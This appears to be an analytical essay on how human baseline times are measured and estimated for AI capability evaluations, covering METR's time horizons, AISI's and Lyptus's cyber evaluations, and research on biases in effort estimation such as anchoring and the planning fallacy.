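For seven long research tasks, METR instead gave everyone eight hours and told them to get the best result they could. It then used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the standard for models. This avoids censored times, because everyone stops at about the same point. But the participants could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than those of unaided people.

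When several people succeeded at a task, METR combined their times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the times together and takes a root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' success better. The ordinary average is better for a cost ratio, however, because someone who pays both people pays for five hours, or two and a half per person. METR estimates that using the ordinary average would raise its human times by about 25%.

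### Contractors and people who know the code

People's familiarity with a project can matter far more than the choice of average. Kwa and colleagues took a few real requests for changes to METR's own software and compared the staff who maintained it with outside contractors. The maintainers then graded the contractors' work from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 or more meant METR could use the work.

| Request | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Contractor's time as a multiple |
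|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Half of a two-part request, slightly altered | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The contractor who spent 113 minutes on the statistical procedure hadn't produced a usable result, so that time is censored and the true multiple is above 5.7. Four requests are too few to establish a typical gap, but even the smallest gap is large enough to reverse a claim about AI. If a contractor with a model could fix the missing file in 20 minutes, the model would have made the contractor four times faster, but the maintainer would still be four times faster than that.

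METR's tasks need less background knowledge than these requests did, which should narrow the gap. Even so, METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an everyday job, and suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Leaving out failures biases the times in the opposite direction, and nobody has shown that the two biases cancel.

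For a harmful task, the better comparison depends on the attacker. A stranger breaking into a company's network knows little about it at first, so the contractor's time is the closer match. The maintainer's time is closer for a disgruntled employee who helped build the network.

### The critics and METR's replies

The main complaint about METR's human times is that the people it timed had too little reason to persist. Kwa and colleagues tried applying their method for models to people and found a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR had been willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They think the figure is artificially low and blame the payment scheme.

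*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model's success rates with those of METR's participants to find the task length at which they are equal. On METR's data, Claude had practically caught up with people, so the calculation gives the absurd horizon in the title. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The doubling is a guess, but the result shows how much a conclusion about human-level performance can depend on how evaluators paid the humans.

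The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data at the end of November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that including the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizon's estimated doubling time, which measures the speed of AI progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could have affected the trend.

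The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also questioned whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for an AI. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Part of the reason may be that human time includes reading the instructions, so two tasks can take people equally long even when only one involves much work.

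One of the paper's main authors had accepted much of this criticism in METR's January note, including that counting failed attempts would increase the human times and that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. The note estimates that different reasonable conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The author argues that METR applied its conventions consistently and mainly wanted to measure a trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors in the human times shouldn't greatly change the rate of growth.

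This is a good defence of the trend, and ErnestScribbler's results support it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a cost ratio. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. But every cost ratio calculated from those times is also halved.

### What has replaced the 2025 data

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the original paper's tasks in January. The new version has more long tasks, but the number of long tasks that people were timed on did not increase.

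| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a timed baseline | 6 | 5 |

METR timed people on 43% of the long tasks in the original version but only 16% in the new one, and estimated the times for the rest. The January note mentions a colleague's concern that if METR systematically misjudges long tasks, it could also misjudge how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

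METR (2026) reported in February that models had already nearly exhausted the new version, meaning they could do almost all the tasks METR had timed people doing. In May, it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. The 2025 times are still useful evidence of how people perform on shorter software tasks, but they can't serve as a baseline for the longest tasks that models now do.

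Timing people on such work would be slow and expensive. The attempts in the original paper lasted about three hours on average. Timing five people on one 100-hour task would take 500 person-hours, a fifth of what METR used for its whole original collection, and some of them would probably not finish.

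## What research shows about estimates of effort

When timing people would cost too much, an evaluator can ask someone to estimate how long the task would take. Any error in that estimate carries over into the cost ratio. For example, someone estimated that the bus report would take 40 hours, but a team finished it in 20.

Most of the evidence on estimates of effort comes from software engineering, where companies estimate how long a job will take and later find out how long it took. Psychologists have also run experiments on small tasks. I know of no comparable research on harmful tasks.

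### How large the errors usually are

Across studies in many fields, estimates of working time are wrong by 20–30% on average. Overestimates are about as common as underestimates, even for small software tasks. Software projects of at least 100 hours, however, have a median overrun of about 20%.

People often quote much larger figures, such as the average cost overrun of 189% for software projects in the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a consulting firm. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold compared this figure with other surveys from the period, which mostly found overruns of about a third. They objected that Standish had asked executives for stories of failure, which would favor bad projects, and that its categories left no room for projects that cost less than planned. They also found the definition of an overrun unclear. One passage in the report gives 189% as the total cost relative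 to the original estimate, which would be an overrun of only 89%.

The critics have the better case because several surveys support the lower figure, while the higher one comes from a single survey whose methods Standish did not fully publish. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, cite a 2003 review of surveys, which put the typical overrun in effort at 30–40%.

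Even so, an evaluator shouldn't simply add a third to every estimate. People are more likely to start a project when they have underestimated the work, so completed projects disproportionately have optimistic estimates. Estimates made purely for research haven't gone through this selection. On the other hand, developers who run short of time can leave features out, which makes the original estimate look more accurate than it was.

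### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a task to be finished sooner than it is. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky argued that people imagine the task going well and ignore how long similar tasks have taken.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that students underestimated how long their own work would take. Those writing an honours thesis expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 48.6 days. In another study by the same researchers, students expected to finish an assignment 1.3 days earlier than they did. Other students who predicted these finishing dates were 1.7 days too pessimistic.

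These studies measured finishing dates, which depend on when people start and what else they have to do. A cost ratio uses hours of work, and the evidence that people underestimate those is weaker.

Some apparent optimism is also a misunderstanding about what an estimate means. Researchers asked software developers to estimate a programming task and then asked what kind of figure they had given:

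| What the developers meant | Share |
|---|---|
| The time if nothing unexpected went wrong | 37% |
| The most likely time | 27% |
| A time they had an even chance of meeting | 5% |
| A time that would very probably be enough | 9% |
| They didn't know | 22% |

All of them had received the same instructions. An evaluator who collects "20 hours" from five people may therefore have collected several different quantities.

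People also barely distinguish between a realistic case and an ideal one. In one experiment, a quarter of the participants didn't change their estimate when told to assume that nothing would go wrong. Asking for the ideal time before the most likely time seems to help. It raised software professionals' estimates of the most likely time by 30%, which made them more realistic in that case.

Experts can estimate effort poorly, especially when judging how long other people will need. In a study of voicemail operations, highly experienced users underestimated the time novices would take by more than the novices themselves did. People with moderate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they still remembered what had been difficult.

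Estimates for teams also suffer because people tend to forget how much time coordination takes. When teams of two and four built the same Lego model, the pairs expected to spend 23 person-minutes in total and spent 36, while the teams of four expected 30 and spent 53. Outside judges did worse, and tended to predict that the larger team would need less total time than the pair.

### Short tasks and long tasks

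The direction of the error may depend on the length of the task. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than 2 minutes and underestimate longer ones, whether they were predicting the time or remembering it.

Whether a task counts as short seems to depend on the other tasks in the set. In an experiment on time perception, people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had appeared. When the times ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds, they made the longest one too short. A week later, when the times ranged from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, they made the same 847 milliseconds too long. Their answers were drawn towards the middle of the range they had recently seen.

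It is harder to tell whether this happens with real projects, because a statistical artefact can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten analysts each write the same bus report, and all of them estimate 20 hours. By chance, some take 15 hours and others take 25. If a researcher calls the 25-hour reports "large" and the 15-hour reports "small", people will seem to underestimate large tasks and overestimate small ones, although all ten did the same task. Sorting tasks by estimated length creates the opposite illusion.

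In a comparison of 13 studies, all seven that sorted tasks by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more. The studies that sorted tasks by estimate found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. Experiments avoid this sorting problem when the researcher sets the size of the task, for example by handing people stacks of paper of different heights to count. These experiments do find that people underestimate larger tasks more, but only for tasks that take minutes.

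If the effect does extend to longer work, a set of estimates covering tasks from ten minutes to ten days will understate how much the tasks differ in length. The baselines would be too high for short tasks, overstating the time AI saves, and too low for long tasks, understating it.

### The same person, a month apart

Besides these systematic errors, estimates vary for no apparent reason, and Grimstad and Jørgensen measured how much. They paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate the effort for 60 small programming tasks in three half-day sessions, about a month apart. All seven had worked on the system the tasks concerned. Six of the tasks appeared twice, and the researchers expected nobody to notice the repeats among so many tasks.

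When a consultant estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate was on average 71% above the lower one, with a median difference of 50%. The difference was more than 25% in 28 of the 42 pairs. One consultant estimated 8 hours for a task in one session and 25 hours in another. Every consultant at least doubled or halved an estimate on one occasion.

A 50% difference between one person's two estimates of the same task would turn a cost ratio of 2 into 3, even with the same AI. Grimstad and Jørgensen calculate that even if people had no bias and the true time lay exactly midway between their two estimates, each estimate would still be wrong by about 20% on average.

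The sample was small, with only seven people, and Grimstad and Jørgensen chose them partly because they had been especially accurate or inaccurate in an earlier experiment. But the conditions favoured consistency, since the task descriptions were clearer than usual and contained little irrelevant information. Estimates were no more consistent for larger tasks, differing by 93% on average when both exceeded eight hours.

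Some of the variation cancels out when people add up their estimates for several tasks. The median difference fell to 36% for the sum of the six repeated tasks. That helps an evaluator who wants an average over many tasks, but not an evaluator whose claim depends on a single long task.

Estimates of the same work also differ from person to person. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite an experiment in which 14 project leaders estimated the same project. Their estimates averaged 28 person-months, with a standard deviation of 18. Part of this spread may reflect different ideas of what they would build rather than error.

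### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that someone sees before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

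Aranda tested whether this happens with software, in an experiment described in a master's thesis and later published with Easterbrook. Twenty-three people, most of them computer science graduate students, read a ten-page description of a program and estimated how many months it would take to deliver. They also received a document quoting a manager at the client, which differed among three groups. In two versions, the manager admitted having no experience with software but guessed how long the project would take; the guess was 2 months in one version and 20 months in the other. In the third version, the manager gave no number.

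| Manager's guess | People | Average estimate, everyone | Average estimate, people who had estimated real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 months | 17.8 months |

The guess of 20 months roughly doubled the estimates, even among experienced people. The guess of 2 months made no statistically significant difference compared with no guess. Aranda suggests that people may be optimistic without prompting, or that the groups may have been too small to show an effect.

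Participants could also say how far off they might be, but this didn't correct for the anchor. The longest times that people in the 2-month group thought possible averaged 8.7 months, while the shortest times in the 20-month group averaged 12.8 months.

Even absurd anchors affect estimates of effort. In an experiment with software professionals, those told nothing about the customer's expectations gave a median estimate of 160 hours. Other groups were told that the customer expected 800, 40 or 4 hours, but that they should ignore this. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours, respectively. If an AI did the job in 20 hours, the ratio of human to AI time could be anything from 3 to 15, depending on which expectation the estimators had heard.

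Mair and Shepperd (2014) report seven anchoring experiments with 410 participants in total. Whether people saw a high or a low anchor explained about a quarter of the variation in their answers, a large effect for a single irrelevant number.

Anchoring may be somewhat weaker in real business. When researchers paid software companies for second opinions on a project, anchors influenced the estimates less than they usually do in a laboratory. A short deadline had the strongest effect. Companies that learned the customer wanted the work done within three weeks estimated fewer hours, although a rush would normally require more people and coordination.

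A person's own previous estimate can also act as an anchor. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, 56 professionals from one company estimated a medium-sized task after estimating either a large or a small one. The median estimate was 195 hours after the large task and 95 after the small one. An evaluator who asks everyone about the same tasks in the same order could therefore introduce a shared error into the whole set of estimates.

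The wording of the question can have a similar effect:

- Professionals who estimated a task in workdays gave figures equivalent to 88 hours, while those who estimated it in hours said 45. On a second, larger task the gap was smaller in relative terms, at 335 hours against 224.
- A description padded with irrelevant background raised the median from 66 hours to 90. A separate experiment with real companies found no such effect from a longer document.
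- Professionals who had to say how much of a project they could finish in 20 hours said about 20%. Given 100 hours, they said 50%, which implies that they would work only half as fast.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Someone who isn't sure how long a task will take can give a range instead of a single number. An evaluator could then report a range for the cost ratio too. But people's ranges are usually much too narrow.

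Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken-Østvold, in *Better Sure Than Safe?*, report four studies of such ranges in software development. In student projects, they asked for a minimum and maximum effort for each of 195 activities, wide enough to contain the actual effort 90% of the time. The ranges contained it for 62% of the activities. When professionals gave 90% ranges for a single project, only 10% of the individual ranges contained the actual effort. After they discussed the project in teams, 40% of the teams' ranges did. The result for the student activities is the better guide, because a single unlucky project can make everyone miss at once.

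People seem not to know what a confidence level means in practice. When researchers asked four groups for ranges, each at a different confidence level (50%, 75%, 90% or 99%), all four gave ranges of about the same width. An evaluator who asks for 90% confidence may therefore get a range about as wide as one who asks for 50%.

Estimators also have a social reason to give ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen and colleagues described two developers to software managers. Both had given ranges that were supposed to contain the actual effort 90% of the time. One developer's ranges were wide and contained it 80% of the time, while the other's were narrow and contained it 60% of the time. Most managers preferred the second developer, whom they judged more skilled.

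### When developers thought AI had saved them time

All of these errors concern work that people haven't yet done. METR's 2025 trial found that people can also misjudge how much time AI has just saved them.

Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. Most tasks took an hour or two. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. The programmer Willison noted that the developers' previous experience with AI tools varied.

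The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Dubach (2026) puts this gap at 39 percentage points.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. On METR's central estimate, it would take 119 minutes with AI, a time ratio of 0.84. The developers thought AI had cut the time by a fifth, which would be a ratio of 1.25. If they knew roughly how long they had worked, they must have thought the task would take 119 ÷ 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without AI, which is almost 50% too high.

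The slowdown itself is now history. It concerned the AI tools of early 2025 and people who knew their projects unusually well. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, which had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
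| Late 2025: 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that they estimated would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. If that estimate was roughly right, the trial was missing the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

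Other problems affected the measurements directly. Developers sometimes worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of a different quality with AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

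The lesson about self-reports has held up better than the slowdown. Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The two results are a reason for caution about the survey's estimate of 2 times for March 2026, though they don't contradict each other, because the survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind.

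Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI will help with, even if they are poor judges of how much. In a reanalysis of METR's data, AI made them 6% faster overall and 12% faster on the tasks where they had predicted a substantial saving.

### Remedies that have evidence behind them

**Records of similar tasks.** Students who looked up how long earlier assignments had taken them, and used those times to predict the next one, were less optimistic about when they would finish. A record of a whole job includes the interruptions and mistakes that people leave out when they imagine the job step by step. But the record has to be typical. One government organisation based its plan for a software project on an earlier project by an exceptionally skilled team, and the new project overran badly.

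Records of past work can also give more realistic ranges. Suppose an analyst estimates 20 hours for the bus report. In the analyst's past work, a fifth of jobs took no more than 90% of the estimate, and four fifths took no more than 150%. Applied to the report, those percentages give a one-in-five chance of finishing within 18 hours and a four-in-five chance of finishing within 30. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of slow jobs, the 90% range is about 14 to 38 hours. With AI the report takes 10 hours, so the range for the cost ratio is about 1.4 to 3.8, and the analyst's record doesn't justify a narrower one.

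In one set of software projects, estimates were 10% too low on average when people used a checklist of activities and 38% too low when they didn't. Splitting a task into parts and estimating each one also tends to raise the total estimate. This helps when the estimate would have been too low, but adds to the error when it was already too high.

At least two studies found that asking people to imagine what could go wrong didn't improve their estimates. Asking for a long list of risks can even backfire, because people who struggle to complete the list may conclude that failure is unlikely.

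The median of several independent estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of them, and usually closer than most. Twelve students guessed the height of the Royal Palace in Oslo, which is 25 metres. Their guesses ranged from 10 to 370 metres, with a median of 26.5. The mean was about 67 metres because one wild guess pulled it up.

Discussion can also make estimates more accurate. Twenty software professionals estimated a project alone and then in five groups of four. The groups were less optimistic and came closer to the actual effort, apparently because members reminded one another of forgotten activities. But in experiments with students, groups were more optimistic than individuals. Planning poker is a sensible compromise, in which everyone writes down an estimate before seeing the others and then explains any large differences. In one software company, it reduced the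 median error from 50% to 33%.

Combining estimates doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If all twelve students had heard someone suggest 200 metres, the median would probably have been far too high.

It is better not to show estimators an anchor, because warning them about it helps only a little. At a seminar on anchoring, researchers explained the effect to software professionals and told them that the next question was meant to mislead them. The professionals then estimated how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. Those who saw a low anchor estimated 12.4 lines on average, and those who saw a high one estimated 35.2. The gap was even larger among people who hadn't heard the explanation.

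Longer training might work better. Mair and Shepperd gave a workshop to 126 of their participants and found a large effect on their estimates. But *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) notes that few studies have tested whether awareness of such biases reduces them, while hundreds have shown that the biases exist.

The safest approach is to never show the estimator the number, which in an AI evaluation is the time the AI took. Even crossing out misleading information in black ink didn't fully remove its influence, so someone other than the estimator should prepare the description.

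Researchers asked professionals to estimate how long other developers had taken on 30 completed tasks, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the actual time. They revealed the actual time after each estimate. The ranges contained it for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. The ranges improved substantially, but they were still too narrow after 20 rounds of feedback.

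People learn much less from ordinary experience. Aranda cites a study of six software project leaders whose estimates did not improve significantly over three years. People also seem to learn less from feedback on their own work than from feedback on someone else's. In another experiment, developers estimated and then completed five tasks, but remained strongly overconfident about their accuracy. Other developers, who saw only the original developer's record on three tasks, judged the uncertainty of the remaining two almost perfectly. They had little information besides that record, whereas the developers doing the work seem to have been distracted by what they knew about the task.

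This kind of feedback requires knowing how long tasks actually take people. An evaluator with a hundred tasks could time people on ten of them and show the estimators those results before they estimate the other ninety.

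## Using estimated hours in AI evaluations

Evaluators often time people on some of their tasks and rely on estimates for the others. AISI, for example, uses a set of cybersecurity tasks to track how quickly models improve. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained practice system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

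AISI uses these hours to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

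The human times are least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed runs for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. AISI acknowledges that its estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed. It also recalculated the trend before Mythos Preview leaving out one model at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check uses the same human times, so it can't detect errors in them.

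### The 20 hours for "The Last Ones"

AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It gives no range or derivation for this estimate, and refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the network. It also doesn't specify whether the 20 hours are one expert's work or a team's elapsed time.

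How the 20-hour estimate was derived matters because different methods produce different errors. If experts estimated each of the 32 steps and AISI added up their estimates, some errors would cancel, but the total might leave out time spent on wrong turns between steps. A single guess for the whole attack might include that time, but nothing would offset an error in it. Without knowing the method, a reader can only treat the 20 hours as an estimated baseline of unknown accuracy.

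Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. Those 22 steps would amount to 69% of the work, or nearly 14 of the 20 hours, only if every step took a person equally long. The network also had no active defenders, so the 20-hour figure doesn't indicate how long an attack on a defended company would take.

### Peters's competition times

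Peters (2025), a software engineer, used estimates far more heavily in a research note. METR had found that models' time horizons on software tasks were doubling roughly every seven months, and Peters wanted to know whether this also held for cyberattacks. The study combined five collections of hacking tasks. The last three in the table come from "capture the flag" contests, in which each challenge hides a piece of text that people can find only by solving it.

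| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, with a few tasks timed |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Fastest time in the original contest |

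Only the 40 CyBench tasks, 7% of the total, had times from a contest. For the three collections marked "with AI help", Peters estimated some tasks by hand, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters admits relying heavily on the AI as the tasks grew longer and more complex, and thinks a security professional would have produced much better estimates.

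Contest times can also misstate how much work a challenge takes. The fastest time comes from the first team to solve a challenge, so it reflects an exceptional performance. If solvers' times varied as much as those of the professionals METR timed, the fastest of 100 solvers would need only about a seventh of the typical time. Most contestants work in teams, so a challenge solved in 7.5 hours might have taken four people up to 30 person-hours. But if a team worked on other challenges first, its contest time would be longer than the time it spent on the challenge being timed.

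Errors in the contest times could also affect the time estimates for the other two sets of contest challenges, because Peters used CyBench tasks as reference points for them. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the fastest time isn't a typical expert's time. Peters (2025) agreed and added that this could be a significant reason for the study's low time horizons.

Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) puts the horizon at about one hour of a median participant's effort, based on a March 2025 contest in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. However, the chart's label refers to the top 1% of human teams, so this comparison group may also have been unusually fast. The challenges and the AI systems differed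 between the two studies, so we can't be certain that the choice of people explains the whole tenfold gap. Either figure could still have been reported in a headline as what AI could do in spring 2025.

### The Lyptus study

By November 2025, Peters was planning a larger study with Jack Payne, who led it. They meant to attempt each task several times instead of once, include real software flaws alongside the contest puzzles, and pay a security professional for time estimates, which they would reconcile with the contest times. The project became the first publication of Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters's funding helped start.

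In its call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered experts paid work on tasks matched to their skills and asked them for "real-world time data". Ten professionals took part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes the result as 291 tasks with records of completed work and time estimates that the professionals had calibrated. The human times are therefore partly measured and partly estimated. Neither Clark nor the news site The Decoder gives the proportion of tasks that somebody completed while being timed, which a reader would need to know before relying on the longest times.

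Money limits how much an independent group can measure. Peters reported on the funding site Manifund that about $10,000 went to the expert participants. At $50 an hour, that would pay for 200 hours, or 20 attempts at a ten-hour task.

The study covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (2026). The last two had 50% time horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024.

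These horizons also depend on how many tokens the models can use. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the two newest models had two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The human times were the same, so this 3.4-fold increase came entirely from the larger budget. Without AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often on its tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. A larger budget also makes each attempt more expensive, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean cheaper work.

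### How far evaluators' estimates miss

METR has tested its own estimates more directly. For some tasks, it had estimated the human time before anyone attempted them, and professionals later completed the same tasks in timed runs. In March, METR (2026) found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, which it inferred from the timed runs. Single timed runs were also imprecise, with about 80% falling within a factor of three of the true time.

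METR also published the statistical distributions behind these figures. Readers can use them to calculate how often each kind of baseline would be within a factor of two of the true time.

| Source of the human time | Chance of being within a factor of 2 | Factor that covers 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 49% | 3.8 |
| One timed run | 63% | 2.7 |
| Two timed runs, combined | 79% | 2.0 |
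| Four timed runs, combined | 92% | 1.6 |

If METR's tasks are a good guide, it is therefore optimistic to say that an estimated baseline is right to within a factor of two. By this standard, the true time for "The Last Ones", estimated at 20 hours, could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. AISI's experts may have estimated more accurately than METR's researchers, especially if they combined several estimates, but that would need evidence.

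The comparison probably makes the estimates look more accurate than they are, because METR could check an estimate only if somebody had finished the task. METR also uses estimates for tasks that nobody finished, and those tasks are presumably harder to judge.

### From an uncertain baseline to an uncertain ratio

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a job takes 100 hours without AI and measures 10 hours with it, a tenfold reduction. If the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the job might take people between 50 and 200 hours without AI. The reduction could then be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, and the time saved anywhere from 40 to 190 hours. If the estimate could be off by a factor of four, the reduction could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 40-fold.

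Uncertainty in the baseline matters most when a company has to compare the ratio with a threshold. Google's old cyber threshold required costs to fall at least tenfold. If the baseline could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the measured ratio would have to be at least 20 to show that a model had reached the threshold, or below 5 to show that it hadn't. If the baseline could be off by a factor of four, those limits would be 40 and 2.5.

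Using many tasks can reduce the random part of the error. If METR's figures apply and the errors are independent, the combined ratio for 100 estimated tasks would usually be within about 14% of the truth. Evaluators have to combine the ratios with a geometric mean, because an ordinary average tends to be too high. For example, if two tasks both have a true ratio of 10 but are estimated at 5 and 20, their ordinary average is 12.5, while their geometric mean is √(5 × 20), or 10.

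Choosing the most striking task makes the problem worse. Overestimates are more common among the tasks with the longest estimated times, so an evaluator who reports the largest ratio will tend to report an exaggerated one. METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimated. It calculates that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

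In a simpler test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, which is some reassurance that the results weren't mainly due to a few greatly overestimated tasks. But as METR points out, this test wouldn't detect a two-hour task estimated at six hours.

### Levels and growth rates

Overestimating every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the measured growth rate of time horizons, but an error that grows with task length does. In this invented example, the true time horizon doubles every five months. The third column shows what the evaluator would measure if every human time were twice its true value. The fourth shows what they would measure if the times were right for one-hour tasks but the exaggeration grew by a quarter each time the task length doubled.

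| Month | True horizon | Every human time doubled | Error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 15 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 15.6 hours |
| Measured doubling time | 5 months | 5 months | 3.8 months |

Evaluators' overestimates grow with task length, which makes AI progress look faster than it is. If they instead underestimated long tasks by more than short ones, progress would look slower than it is.

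The size of the distortion depends on the period. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, that would add one doubling and shorten the estimated doubling time by about 7%. METR reported in January that adding random noise to the human times made little difference.

The same error would matter far more over a shorter period. In the nine months after METR's original paper, time horizons rose about sixfold, doubling every 3.5 months. If the human times for the long tasks that only the newer models could do were twice what they should have been, the true rise would have been threefold, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. The wide range of task lengths therefore makes the trend since 2019 robust to this error, but not claims that progress has recently sped up. The drop in AISI's estimated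 doubling time from eight months to 4.7 has the same weakness, because the long tasks that newer models now solve have the fewest timed runs.

The two studies that Peters worked on show how much both the level and the trend can change. Their newest models were about eight months apart. At Lyptus's recent rate of growth, a six-minute horizon should have risen to about 16 minutes in that time, but Lyptus measured more than three hours, nearly twelve times as much. The doubling time since 2019 was about five months in Peters's first study and 9.8 months in Lyptus's. On the faster trend, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been well under a second, but Lyptus put it at about 30 seconds.

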